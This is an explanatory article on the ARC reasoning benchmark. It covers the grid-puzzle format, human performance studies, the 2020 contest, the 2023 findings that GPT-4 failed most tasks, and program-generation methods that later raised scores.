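# Language models and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus: how the 2023 verdict of failure was overturned by 2025

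## What is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, and what does a score on it mean?

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a collection of 1,000 puzzles about coloured grids. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, created it in 2019 to test intelligence in both people and machines. Each puzzle, or task, shows a few pairs of grids in which the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The corpus is now called ARC-AGI-1 (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) to distinguish it from later versions such as the harder ARC-AGI-2.

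ARC became a test case in the dispute over what language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, can do. In 2023 several research groups reported that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, solved few of the tasks, and some concluded that such models lack abstract reasoning. In December 2024 a pre-release OpenAI system, o3-preview, scored 87.5% on a set of 100 unpublished tasks. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2024) discussed the result in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* the day after it was announced. By September 2026 *PotARCin* (2026), a study of how robust such results are, had described the original corpus as nearly saturated, meaning that the best systems have little room left to improve on it. These scores are hard to interpret without knowing the puzzles, the scoring rules and how well humans do.

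### One task, drawn and written out

An ARC grid is 1 to 30 cells high and 1 to 30 cells wide, and each cell has one of ten colours. The median grid is 9 cells high and 10 wide, and a task has 3.3 example pairs on average (Chollet, 2019, *On the Measure of Intelligence*). The data files store each colour as a digit, such as 0 for black (usually the background), 1 for blue, 2 for red, 3 for green and 6 for magenta. The invented task below uses the same format but is much smaller than most real tasks.

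```
             Input      Output

Example 1    0 2 0      0 2 0
             0 0 0      0 2 0
             0 0 0      0 2 0

Example 2    0 0 0      0 0 0
             1 0 0      1 0 0
             0 0 0      1 0 0

Test         0 0 3      ?
             0 0 0
             6 0 0
```

From the first example alone, a solver might guess that a coloured cell fills its whole column. The second example rules this out, because the cell above the blue one stays black. A rule that fits both is that every coloured cell grows a line downwards to the bottom edge. The test grid has two coloured cells where the examples had one, and its colours are new, so the solver must also see that neither the number nor the colour matters. The green cell extends down the right-hand column, and the magenta cell, already at the bottom, stays as it is:

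```
0 0 3
0 0 3
6 0 3
```

The solver builds this output from scratch and must choose its height and width as well as its colours. On the official measure every cell has to be right, so a grid with eight of its nine cells right is a failure. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* mentions that some developers also track the share of correct cells.

People see the task as coloured squares, but a language model usually receives it as text. A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It reads and writes in tokens, short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a digit. The prompt is the text a user gives the model to continue or answer. Sampling means drawing each next token at random according to the probabilities the model assigns, so one prompt can produce different answers on different runs. Fine-tuning means training an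 existing model further on a smaller, specialised set of examples, which changes its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned.

Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023), in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, tested GPT-4 on a set of easier ARC-style tasks and wrote each row of a grid as digits between square brackets. In that notation, and with labels like those that Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev (2023) used in *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, the invented task becomes:

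```
Case 0:
Input:
[0 2 0] [0 0 0] [0 0 0]
Output:
[0 2 0] [0 2 0] [0 2 0]

Case 1:
Input:
[0 0 0] [1 0 0] [0 0 0]
Output:
[0 0 0] [1 0 0] [1 0 0]

Case 2:
Input:
[0 0 3] [0 0 0] [6 0 0]
Output:
```

The correct continuation is `[0 0 3] [0 0 3] [6 0 3]`. Direct prompting means showing a model text like this and taking the grid it writes as its answer. Researchers vary the text around the grids. Mitchell and colleagues began with general instructions, a list of ideas that might matter, such as symmetry, counting and containment, and one solved example. After a wrong answer, they asked the model to try again, at most twice.

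The text form doesn't directly show which cells are vertical neighbors, as the picture does. The red cell touches the cell below it in the drawn grid, but two other digits separate them in the text, and 29 would separate them in a grid 30 cells wide.

### What Chollet set out to measure

AI researchers have long compared machines with people at particular skills, such as chess or video games. Chollet objected that, with unlimited training data or enough knowledge written in by hand, developers can bring a system to any level of skill at a chosen task without making it any better at other tasks. A person's skill at chess is evidence of a general ability to learn, because the person must have learned the game, whereas a chess program's skill is mainly evidence of its builders' ability.

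He therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. His full definition uses algorithmic information theory, the mathematics of how short a program can be and still produce given data, but he also gives a schematic version. Each task contributes to a system's intelligence roughly the expected value of:

```
skill × generalisation difficulty
---------------------------------
       priors + experience
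```

Skill is the level the system reaches. Generalisation difficulty is roughly how much the situations it must handle differ from those it has met. Priors are what it knew at the start, and experience is what it has been shown since. The definition averages this quantity over many tasks. If two systems reach the same skill at the same tasks, the one that needed less prior knowledge and experience is more intelligent.

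ARC is designed to keep the denominator of that fraction small and similar for all test-takers. Chollet restricted the priors to "core knowledge", a term from developmental psychology for what people have innately or acquire very early. It includes the ideas that objects hold together and persist, and that some things pursue goals. It also includes counting and comparing small quantities (below about ten) and elementary geometry such as lines, symmetry, rotation, and inside and outside. The tasks involve no language and no pictures of real things. To limit experience, Chollet gave only a few examples per task, made every task different and created most of them by hand, because anyone with an automatic generator could produce unlimited practice tasks. He also kept some tasks secret from developers as well as their systems, because a developer who has seen a task can write its solution into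 the program.

An ARC score is the fraction of tasks solved, and it doesn't account for a system's priors or experience. A system that has practised on a million similar puzzles gets the same score as one that has practised on none if they give the same answers. The score therefore measures efficiency rather than skill only if the test conditions hold, and Chollet openly acknowledged that they might not. He thought shortcuts might exist because ARC had only 1,000 tasks and some of their ideas overlapped. Nor had anyone shown that success on ARC predicts success at anything else. Chollet conjectured that a program that solved ARC as well as people do could learn a wide range of human tasks from a handful of demonstrations, but he called this highly speculative and allowed that it might be entirely wrong.

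### The sets of tasks and the rules of scoring

The 2019 release had 400 training tasks, 400 public evaluation tasks and 200 hidden ones. In 2024, Chollet and Mike Knoop founded the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs contests and tests commercial models on ARC. Those models run on their makers' servers, so testing them means sending the tasks to those companies. To avoid exposing the tasks that decide its contests, the foundation added a fourth set, the semi-private one, which ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1* page dates to the middle of that year.

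| Set | Tasks | Who can see them | Attempts at each test grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 400 | Anyone | Three under the 2019 rules, two later |
| Public evaluation | 400 | Anyone | Three under the 2019 rules, two later |
| Semi-private evaluation | 100 | The organisers, and model providers during a test | Two |
| Private evaluation | 100 | The organisers and a few trusted parties | Three in the 2020 contest, two from 2024 |

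Scores from different sets are not directly comparable because the sets differ in difficulty. Chollet deliberately made the training tasks easier. The three evaluation sets were supposed to match one another, but ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* reported evidence that the public one is easier than the private one. It did not establish why, but the possible reasons it listed included the small number of tasks, uneven difficulty from the start, and contamination, meaning the presence of test tasks or close variants in a model's training data. The public tasks have been on the internet since 2019, so a score on them may partly reflect memorisation. The semi-private set is better protected. ARC Prize's testing policy requires providers to keep no data from a test, though it acknowledges that some tasks may leak over time. Under the same policy, a submission's public and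 semi-private scores count as in agreement if they differ by no more than ten percentage points.

The number of attempts matters too. LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024), in *H-ARC*, gave all 800 public tasks to people recruited online and recorded how many they had solved after each try:

| Average solved by people | After one attempt | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | 59.9% | 72.6% | 76.2% |
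| Public evaluation set | 47.8% | 60.2% | 64.2% |

A second try raised scores by more than 12 points on each set, about as much as the difference between the sets, while a third try added only about four.

Scores also vary by chance. If a system's true success rate is 50%, its score on 100 tasks has a standard error of five points, so scores from 40% to 60% would be unremarkable. With 400 tasks, the standard error is half as large. Mitchell considered 100 tasks too few for strong conclusions. What counts as a success also varies, because a few tasks have two or three test grids. Under the 2019 rules, a solver had to get all of them right. Later scoring gave credit for each correct grid, so a set of 100 tasks can yield a score of 87.5%. LeGris and colleagues used only the first test grid of every task.

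### How well people do

Chollet's own evidence that people can solve ARC was slight, since it showed only that at least one of three people with high IQs had solved each task. Johnson, Vong and colleagues (2021) ran the first proper study, *Fast and flexible*. They recruited 95 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and gave each person 10 tasks from a pool of 40. Participants had three attempts at each task and solved 83.8% on average. This is the origin of the 84% or 85% that later writers often give for human performance on ARC. But all 40 tasks came from the easy training set, and the researchers had left out any with an output grid larger than 15 by 15.

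The study by LeGris and colleagues, from the same laboratory, is much larger, with 1,729 people and typically ten to twelve per task. Its averages after three attempts, 76.2% and 64.2%, are well below the earlier figure. The evaluation average is uncertain partly because 242 of the 946 participants on those tasks left before the end. It would be 55.9% if they had failed the rest of their tasks and 68.9% if they had solved them. About a third of the participants solved every evaluation task they tried, and a sixth solved none. Still, 790 of the 800 tasks were solved by at least one person.

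The highest scores in the range came from two people who tested the private set. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on that year's contest, repeats that they scored 97% and 98% and between them solved every task. Two people are too few to represent the population, so their result is best read as proof that the private tasks can be solved.

"Human level" on ARC can therefore mean about 60%, for an average online worker with two attempts at the public evaluation tasks, or nearly 100%, for a capable and motivated person. A machine that scores 75% does better than the average online worker but far worse than the capable, motivated person. Estimates of how long people need also differ. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) puts the average at about 30 seconds a task, whereas the participants of Johnson and colleagues took just over three minutes. They spent 36 seconds before their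 first action, so they may have spent most of their time drawing the answer rather than finding the rule.

### The 2020 contest

The first public contest took place in 2020 on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, it drew 913 teams and had a prize fund of $20,000. The organisers ran each entrant's program on 100 hidden tasks, allowing three guesses for each test grid. The winner solved 21% of the tasks and the runner-up solved 19%. Combined, the two programs solved about 31%, so at most about nine tasks were solved by both.

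Neither program contained a language model. Both used program synthesis, a search for a short computer program that turns every example input into its output. Moskvichev and colleagues, who later obtained the winner's code, describe how it worked. The programmer had written 142 grid operations by hand, such as splitting a grid into background and connected objects, rotating or reflecting it, and picking out the object with the most coloured cells. The program tried chains of these operations on the example inputs. If a chain reproduced the example outputs, the program ran it on the test grid. It also tried altered copies of the examples, with the grids flipped or the colours exchanged.

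Chollet had sketched this general approach in 2019. Even the invented task above shows its weakness. The search finds the answer in one step if the author has supplied an operation that extends a cell to the edge of the grid, but fails however long it runs if no combination of the available operations has that effect. The winning solution's author did not think it brought general AI any closer.

Even so, in April 2023, a month after the release of GPT-4, the best result on the hidden tasks was still 31%. Language models thus had two scores to beat, 21% for a single program and 31% for the pair, both set on the hidden tasks with three guesses per task. The winning program, which scored 21% in the contest, solved 57.5% of the 40 easy training tasks that Johnson and colleagues gave to people. A language model that solved a quarter of those training tasks would have scored above 21% but still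 done much worse than the winning program.

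## What did researchers claim in 2023, and on what evidence?

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and researchers at Microsoft soon wrote that it showed "sparks of artificial general intelligence". ARC was a suitable test of that claim because its tasks involve no language, which leaves a model less room to succeed by repeating what people have written. By the end of May, three other groups had tried GPT-4 on ARC tasks or close imitations of them. All three used direct prompting and found that it failed most of the tasks. Several more studies, up to early 2024, had similar results.

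Researchers' conclusions differed more than the models' scores did. Some claimed only that a particular model had reached a given score with a given prompt. Others concluded that GPT-4 lacks the ability to form abstractions. A few held that language models in general lack it, which would suggest that building larger ones will not help. By itself, a low score establishes only the first of these claims.

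### About one task in ten

In *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners* (2023), Gendron, Witbrock and colleagues gave eight language models ARC tasks written as arrays of digits and asked for the answer directly. GPT-4 solved 11.9% of them and text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, solved 10.5%. GPT-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI had tuned for chat, solved 3.3%, and five small open models solved between 0.5% and 1.5%. Among the study's other tests, GPT-4 did better at working out which function turns one list into another (51%) and at puzzles modelled on Raven's matrices, a long-established intelligence test (33% to 41%, depending on the wording).

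The group also tried techniques that help language models with other problems. Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, slightly lowered GPT-4's score on the list functions, from 51.4% to 47.6%. Asking for a computer program instead of an answer did not generally help either. The researchers inferred that "the quality of the prompt has little impact on the answer quality", but they based this on comparisons using the list functions and other data sets, not ARC.

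Two months later, Mirchandani, Xia and colleagues (2023) reported almost the same ARC scores in *Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines* but saw them as encouraging. Text-davinci-003 solved 85 of the 800 public tasks and GPT-4 solved 77. The researchers worked on robotics and wanted to know whether a model trained on text could continue patterns of any kind, such as the successive positions of a robot arm. Nobody had trained these models on grid puzzles, yet they solved more tasks than some programs built specifically for ARC. The group concluded that language models may serve as basic versions of "general pattern machines".

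The two groups judged success by different standards. Gendron and colleagues asked whether the models could reason soundly, and solving one task in ten is a failure by that standard. Mirchandani and colleagues asked whether the models could handle abstract patterns at all without special training, so one in ten was a surprisingly high score.

Mirchandani and colleagues also tested whether the models had memorised the public tasks. They replaced the ten digits with tokens drawn at random from the model's vocabulary, so a grid might contain tokens such as "falls", "Chev" and "2010". Across five such random alphabets, text-davinci-003 still solved 44 tasks on average, about half as many as with digits. Remembering the published digit grids would help little with these versions, so at least part of the ability did not come from memorisation. The cause of the drop is less clear, because unfamiliar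 symbols could make a task harder even for a model that had never seen it.

They also found that the spaces between digits affected how well models did. ARC was already part of BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, and many models had scored at or near zero on that version. It wrote the cells of a row without spaces, so some models read two neighbouring digits as one token. "8686" became "86" and "86", and its mirror image "6868" became "68" and "68". A model receives each token as a separate item, and nothing in "86" and "68" shows directly that they contain the same two digits in opposite order, so the pattern the model was supposed to find was no longer visible in its input. When each cell had its own token, text-davinci-003 solved one task in ten.

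### Why a grid is hard to read as text

Xu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, looked more closely at how the written form of a grid affects GPT-4. They began with 50 tasks that they considered among the easiest in the corpus because ARGA, a program-synthesis system by some of the same researchers, had solved them with a set of only 15 functions. They wrote the cells in four ways and used two prompts, one with instructions only and one that added two simple solved tasks with step-by-step explanations.

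At best, GPT-4 solved 13 of the 50 tasks, when the prompt used colour names with separators and included the solved tasks. At worst it solved 5, when the prompt used unseparated digits and left out the solved tasks. GPT-3.5 never solved more than 5. With the best combination, GPT-4 solved 81 of the full set of 400 training tasks, or 20%. That isn't far below its 26% on the supposedly easiest 50, so tasks that were easy for ARGA were not especially easy for GPT-4.

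GPT-4 gave correct reasoning for only three of the 13 grids it got right, and for some tasks it gave no reasoning at all, although the prompt had shown it how. A correct grid was therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 had found the intended rule. The other ten answers weren't necessarily luck, though, because a model's written explanation need not describe the computation that produced its answer.

Part of the trouble was that writing a grid row by row separates cells that are vertical neighbours. Suppose that a 4 by 4 grid contains a horizontal bar of three cells, and that someone turns the grid by 90 degrees:

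```
Horizontal bar     Vertical bar

0 0 0 0            0 0 4 0
4 4 4 0            0 0 4 0
0 0 0 0            0 0 4 0
0 0 0 0            0 0 0 0

As a sequence, leaving out the line breaks:

Horizontal:  0 0 0 0 4 4 4 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0
Vertical:    0 0 4 0 0 0 4 0 0 0 4 0 0 0 0 0
```

In the sequence, the horizontal bar stays in one piece, but the vertical bar is split into three cells, with three zeros between neighbouring cells. To recognise the vertical bar as one object, the model has to use the grid's width to work out that the cells are exactly one row apart. Widths differ between tasks, and often between the grids of one task, so the model can't rely on a fixed distance.

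Xu and colleagues tested this explanation with three types of task, which involved filling, moving and piling up. They made 50 tasks of each type with horizontal objects and 50 with vertical ones. They also tried a different input, in which ARGA first divided each grid into objects and the prompt listed those objects and their attributes instead of the rows of cells. GPT-4 solved the following numbers out of 50:

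| Type of task | Grid, horizontal objects | Grid, vertical objects | Object list, horizontal | Object list, vertical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill | 46 | 1 | 48 | 49 |
| Move | 12 | 0 | 21 | 20 |
| Pile | 32 | 0 | 42 | 37 |

Turning a task on its side leaves its rule unchanged. GPT-4 could apply the filling rule to 46 horizontal tasks, so it cannot have failed 49 of the 50 vertical ones because it didn't grasp the rule. The object list almost eliminated the difference between the orientations. These results are the clearest evidence from 2023 that a low ARC score could reflect difficulty reading the grid as well as difficulty reasoning about it.

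The same researchers also built 1D-ARC, a set of puzzles whose grids are a single row, so every object stays in one piece. GPT-4 still failed many of them. It solved 33 of 50 tasks in which a block moves by one cell, but only 12 when the block moves by three cells and 14 when its new colour depends on its size. With object lists, those scores rose to 50, 49 and 40.

On the 50 original ARC tasks, the object lists raised GPT-4's score from 13 to 23, and 20 of the 23 correct answers came with correct reasoning. This gain probably overstates what reading the grids better would achieve on its own. ARGA had solved all 50 tasks, so its way of dividing grids was bound to suit them. For each task, the researchers also used the division that ARGA had judged best for finding the solution, so the list could already contain part of that solution. They acknowledged this and advised readers to credit the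 combined system, not GPT-4 alone. On the full training set, the gain was proportionally much smaller, from 81 tasks to 97.

### ConceptARC

Moskvichev and colleagues had a different complaint about ARC, that solving one task about counting doesn't show that a system can count, because it may have used a trick that happens to work there. Their test, ConceptARC, covers 16 concepts with ten new tasks for each. Under "same and different", one task is to keep only objects of the same shape, another is to keep lines that point the same way, and a third depends on whether the two halves of a grid are identical. Each task has three test grids, for a total of 480. A solver that succeeds across all the tasks for a concept probably has that concept. The tasks are meant to be easier than the originals, because a test that every machine fails cannot show progress.

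The human results come from 415 people, who saw the tasks as coloured pictures. The researchers had excluded another 67 for giving empty or nonsensical explanations or for failing the simplest tasks, so the average of 91% describes people who were making an effort. GPT-4 received the tasks as digits, in a prompt containing little more than the labelled grids. People and machines had three guesses at each test grid.

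Six months later, Mitchell and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the first study, called that prompt overly simple and repeated the test with the fuller one. The table shows the percentage of test grids solved for some of the concepts and for all 16 combined. "Contest winner" is the program that won the 2020 Kaggle contest.

| Concept | People | Contest winner | GPT-4, bare prompt | GPT-4, fuller prompt |
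|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top and bottom (2D) | 95 | 60 | 23 | 60 |
| Above and below | 90 | 70 | 23 | 50 |
| Copy | 94 | 23 | 23 | 37 |
| Order | 83 | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| Extend to boundary | 93 | 77 | 7 | 20 |
| Extract objects | 86 | 43 | 3 | 13 |
| All 16 concepts | 91 | 52 | 19 | 33 |

Both GPT-4 columns show results at a temperature of zero. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and at zero the model nearly always picks the most likely one. At a temperature of 0.5, GPT-4 scored 25% with the bare prompt and 33% with the fuller prompt, which was also its score with the fuller prompt at zero.

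The fuller instructions may not account for all of the improvement. At a temperature of zero, repeating the same prompt tends to produce the same answer, so second and third guesses add little unless the prompt asks for a different one. Mitchell and colleagues did ask for a different answer, which may be why temperature no longer mattered in their study. They also used a version of GPT-4 dated June 2023, after the first study appeared, and OpenAI may have changed the model in ways that affected its score. GPT-4's score on some concepts more than doubled within six months, without a new generation of model. Its overall score was still well below the contest winner's 52% and just over a third of the human average.

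The comparison with people could be criticized because they had seen pictures and GPT-4 had not. Mitchell and colleagues therefore tested GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, on the 48 simplest ConceptARC tasks. People solved 95% of these and text-only GPT-4 solved 69%, while GPT-4V solved 23% with a solved example in the prompt and 25% without one. Xu and colleagues gave their 50 easy tasks to GPT-4V by hand, and it solved two.

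These results leave open whether text was a handicap, because GPT-4V was poor at reading the pictures. It could not consistently turn an image of a grid into digits or colour names, so Mitchell and colleagues asked it to describe the answer in words. They scored only this description, regardless of whether the model had stated the right rule. A score of 25% therefore doesn't distinguish errors in reading the image from errors in reasoning.

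### Extra guesses and longer reasoning

By early 2024 researchers were trying harder to improve the models' performance, with mixed results. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee (2024), in *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning*, added two altered copies of each task, one rotated by 90 degrees and one with its rows and columns swapped, so that vertical objects in the original became horizontal in the copies. With one guess at the original task, GPT-4 solved 59 of the 400 training tasks and 15 of the 400 public evaluation tasks. With three guesses spread over the three versions, it solved 85 and 32. The improvement therefore combines the effects of changing the grid's orientation and guessing more often.

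Even these scores may be too low, because Bober-Irizar and Banerjee found no way to give every cell exactly one token in GPT-4's encoding. They left the digits unseparated, the format that had done worst in Xu and colleagues' comparison. Xu and colleagues had solved 81 of the same 400 training tasks with one guess each, 22 more than Bober-Irizar and Banerjee solved with GPT-4's first guesses.

The winner of the 2020 contest did far better than GPT-4 on the same public tasks, solving 209 in the easier set and 160 in the harder one, though its author had based its operations partly on solutions to 100 of the harder tasks. But GPT-4 and DreamCoder, a program-synthesis system that Bober-Irizar and Banerjee adapted to ARC, solved largely different tasks. DreamCoder solved 70 of the training tasks, GPT-4 solved only 37% of those 70, and together they solved 129.

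Lee, Sim and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models*, instead varied how GPT-4 reasoned before it answered. They drew 100 tasks at random from the public evaluation set and ran each of three methods on them five times. Chain-of-thought prompting solved 10.2% on average. Least-to-most prompting, in which the model splits a task into steps and carries them out in turn, solved 5.6%. Tree-of-thought prompting, in which the model proposes several candidates at each step and votes on them, solved 6.2%. When the researchers counted only correct answers with correct reasoning, the scores were 4.0%, 3.0% and 2.4%.

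The researchers concluded that the low scores "cannot be attributed to the limitations of specific prompting techniques" and blamed "the fundamental reasoning capabilities of LLMs" (large language models). Their evidence is too weak to support that conclusion. All three methods had GPT-4 reason in text about grids that it also received as text, so any difficulty caused by the text format would affect all of them. Chain-of-thought prompting also produced nearly twice as many correct answers as the least successful method, which suggests that the method matters. The human average of 80% that the researchers used for comparison is well above the 64% that LeGris and colleagues later measured on the evaluation set.

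### How far the conclusions went

The claims about scores still hold, because they report test results that later systems can't change. For example, GPT-4 solved 13 of 50 chosen tasks with the best of several written formats.

The claim that GPT-4 lacks abstraction comes mainly from the ConceptARC studies. Moskvichev and colleagues took the low scores of all the programs they tested, including GPT-4, to indicate "a failure to develop the abstractions that ARC is meant to test". The limitations they listed included the small number of tasks and a few tasks with more than one reasonable answer, but not the prompt. Mitchell and colleagues wrote that even with better prompting GPT-4 "lacks basic abstract reasoning abilities tested by this corpus". In their conclusion they wrote, more mildly, that the results "support the hypothesis" that GPT-4 cannot form abstractions robustly, and they allowed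 in the final sentence that "other methods of prompting or task representation would increase the performance".

That caveat matters because inferring a missing ability from a low score depends on elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. If a different prompt would raise the score a great deal, the first score is weak evidence of what the model can do. There was already reason to worry about this in 2023. The fuller prompt raised GPT-4's ConceptARC score by a third or by almost three quarters, depending on the temperature. Object lists raised its score on the 50 easy tasks by about three quarters, though with outside help. Replacing unseparated digits with comma-separated colour names, while keeping the same instructions, raised its score from 5 to 12 of the same 50. If GPT-4 simply lacked the ability and the tests had measured that well, its scores should not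 have changed so much with the format.

None of these changes, however, brought GPT-4 close to human performance. Its ConceptARC score had risen from 19% to 33%, so it was reasonable to expect better prompts to raise it somewhat further, but there was no evidence that they would raise it to the human score of 91%. At the end of 2023, it was fair to say that GPT-4 did not abstract as robustly as people under any prompt tried so far. It was wrong to conclude that GPT-4 could not abstract, because it solved some tasks in nearly every concept group, and an older model still solved dozens of ARC tasks when they were encoded with random symbols.

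Claims about language models in general had less evidence behind them. Gendron and colleagues hypothesised that current models "lack fundamental properties for strong abstract reasoning tasks and human-like cognition". They tested existing models and also trained LLaMA2, a small open model, on the Raven-style puzzles. Its score on new puzzles of the same layout rose from 14% to 98%, but it reached only 56% and 54% on two layouts that were not used in this training. They interpreted the drop as a failure to generalise, but the model had scored 7% and 0% on those layouts before the training, so a good part of what it learned did carry over.

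Xu and colleagues wrote of "some intrinsic limitations of the LLM framework", but in the same sentence they said that their work shows, to some extent, how to resolve them. They also noted that another group had raised ARC scores with hypothesis search, in which a language model proposes rules and turns them into programs. Ma, Zhang and Zhu (2023) made the boldest claim in *Brain in a Vat*. They argued that a system trained only to predict text has no contact with the things words refer to, and that its output is therefore "confined within the training data". Their argument is philosophical, supported by a survey of other people's tests. For ARC, they reprinted the scores from Gendron and colleagues and ran no new experiment.

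The further prediction that larger models would not help had the least support. Ma and colleagues warned that bigger models sometimes do worse, but the evidence they cited came from other kinds of test. On ARC, larger models did better. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee tested four sizes of LLaMA, a family of open models that Meta had trained in similar ways. With three guesses per task, the models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) solved 13, 15, 24 and 37 of the 400 training tasks. They thought the trend would probably continue beyond the models then available, though they called its extent an open question. They also expected "significant gains" from different models and prompts.

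## How did having models write programs raise the scores?

Asking a language model for a program instead of a grid does little by itself to raise scores. In *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis*, Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer (2025) asked several models for one Python program per task. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, solved 8% of the public evaluation tasks, and three small open models solved between 1% and 2%. Scores rose when researchers asked for hundreds or thousands of programs per task and used the example pairs to pick out the good ones. In 2024 this method raised the score of GPT-4o, OpenAI's successor to GPT-4, from about 5% to 43% on the semi-private tasks without further training.

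### Write, run, revise and vote

The details vary, but the method usually has four steps:

1. The model receives the task and writes a Python program intended to turn each input into its output. Some versions have it state the rule in words first. Because of sampling, each request can produce a different program.
2. A computer runs every program on the example inputs and compares the results with the example outputs.
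3. Programs that fail either drop out or go back to the model, together with their wrong output and a request for a correction.
4. The surviving programs run on the test input. Each resulting grid counts as a vote, and the grids with the most votes become the submitted guesses.

For the invented task in which coloured cells grow lines downwards, a model might write:

```
def transform(grid):
    for r in range(1, len(grid)):
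        for c in range(len(grid[0])):
            if grid[r][c] == 0:
                grid[r][c] = grid[r-1][c]
    return grid
```

This program works down the grid and gives each black cell the colour of the cell above it. It solves both examples and the test.

Direct prompting has no equivalent of step 2, because there is nothing to compare the model's grid for the test input with. A program can also be run on the example inputs, whose correct outputs are given in the task. Berman, in *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*, gave this as his reason for asking for programs. The check needs no human judge and takes almost no compute compared with generating the program. Running a program is also exact, so the model doesn't have to write out as many as 900 cells without a mistake.

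A program can pass this check and still be wrong, because two or three examples seldom rule out every rule but one. Here is a faulty program for the same task:

```
def transform(grid):
    colour = max(max(row) for row in grid)
    for r in range(1, len(grid)):
        for c in range(len(grid[0])):
            if grid[r-1][c] == colour:
                grid[r][c] = colour
    return grid
```

The program finds the highest digit in the grid and extends only cells of that colour. Each example has just one colour besides black, so the program passes. In the test grid, the highest digit is 6, which stands for the magenta cell already at the bottom, so the program never extends the green cell into a line. Voting among the programs that pass the examples gives some protection against such errors. Correct programs all produce the same grid, even when their code differs, while faulty ones often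 produce different grids. The vote fails if most of the programs make the same mistake.

### What 2,048 tries can achieve

Suppose that a model writes a correct program for a certain task once in 1,000 tries. Each program then has a 0.999 chance of being wrong. The chance that 2,048 independent programs are all wrong is 0.999 multiplied by itself 2,048 times, or about 0.13, so the chance that at least one is right is about 87%. In general, if each try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is:

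```
1 − (1 − p)^k
```

The result depends heavily on p:

| Chance that one program is right | 64 programs | 2,048 programs | 65,536 programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 47% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.6% | 19% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.06% | 2% | 48% |

In *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, Greenblatt (2024) found that the score rose by about three percentage points each time he doubled the number of programs, or about 15 points from 64 programs to 2,048. If every program had a 1-in-1,000 chance of solving its task, the same increase would raise the score from 6% to 87%. The actual gain was probably smaller because p, the chance that a single program solves the task, varies enormously between tasks. One would expect a steady gain of three points per doubling if about a tenth of the tasks had values of p between 1 in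 100 and 1 in 1,000, another tenth between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, and so on.

For some tasks p may be close to zero. All the programs come from one model given nearly the same prompt, so if it misreads a large grid once, it will probably misread it nearly every time. A clearer description of the grid can then help more than thousands of extra tries. The formula also gives only the chance that the collection contains a correct program. The search still has to choose that program over any faulty ones that fit the examples.

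### GPT-4 with dozens of programs

Researchers had already applied the method to GPT-4 while others were still reporting its failures under direct prompting. *Hypothesis Search* (Wang, Zelikman and colleagues, September 2023) had GPT-4 propose 64 rules for each task in plain English, condense them to eight, and write eight programs for each remaining rule. GPT-4 then had two rounds to correct programs that failed. The researchers compared this with simpler methods, and with versions in which people selected the correct rules from GPT-4's list or wrote the rules themselves. They first used 40 random tasks and later, in a revised version of the paper, 100. All the tasks came from the easy training set, and each method had one guess per test grid.

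| Method | 40 tasks | 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 12.5% | 17% |
| Programs without stated rules | 17.5% | 23% |
| Programs from GPT-4's condensed rules | 27.5% | 30% |
| Programs from GPT-4's rules, selected by people | 37.5% | 33% |
| Programs from rules written by people | 37.5% | 45% |

The automatic version solved 13 more of the 100 tasks than direct prompting. It isn't clear how much of this gain came from stating rules in words. On the 40 tasks, programs written from the condensed rules solved 17.5% before any feedback, the same as programs written without rules, and 27.5% after two rounds of feedback. The 27.5% may be too low because, to save money, Wang and colleagues generated programs only for the 21 tasks where annotators had found a correct rule among GPT-4's 64, and counted the other 19 as failures.

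In the last row of the table, GPT-4 only had to program a rule that a person had written, and it still failed on 55 of the 100 tasks. Some rules were hard to program, such as one that involved filling an irregular shape with an irregular pattern, and some descriptions were ambiguous. The older GPT-3.5 mostly produced meaningless rules of its own, but with rules written by people it solved 32.5% of the 40 tasks, not far below GPT-4's 37.5%, though GPT-3.5 wrote more programs per task. A model can therefore fail an ARC task because it can't program the rule, as well as because it can't find it.

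In *Large Language Model (LLM) as a System of Multiple Expert Agents* (October 2023), Tan and Motani gave GPT-4 more help. They described each task in up to three ways: as a grid of letters, a list of objects and a list of coordinates. They also supplied ready-made functions for common operations and asked GPT-4 to combine these instead of writing everything from scratch. Their 20 "agents" were all GPT-4, with prompts that used different combinations of the descriptions. Each agent tried each task three times, with up to three rounds of feedback.

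The system solved 50 of 111 tasks, or 45%, and feedback accounted for seven of those successes. Tan and Motani compared this score with the record at the time, 30.5%, but that record was for the hidden tasks, while they used only training tasks short enough to fit in GPT-4's prompt. They had also designed the functions after looking at the first 50 training tasks, so the functions may have suited some of the 111 tasks unusually well.

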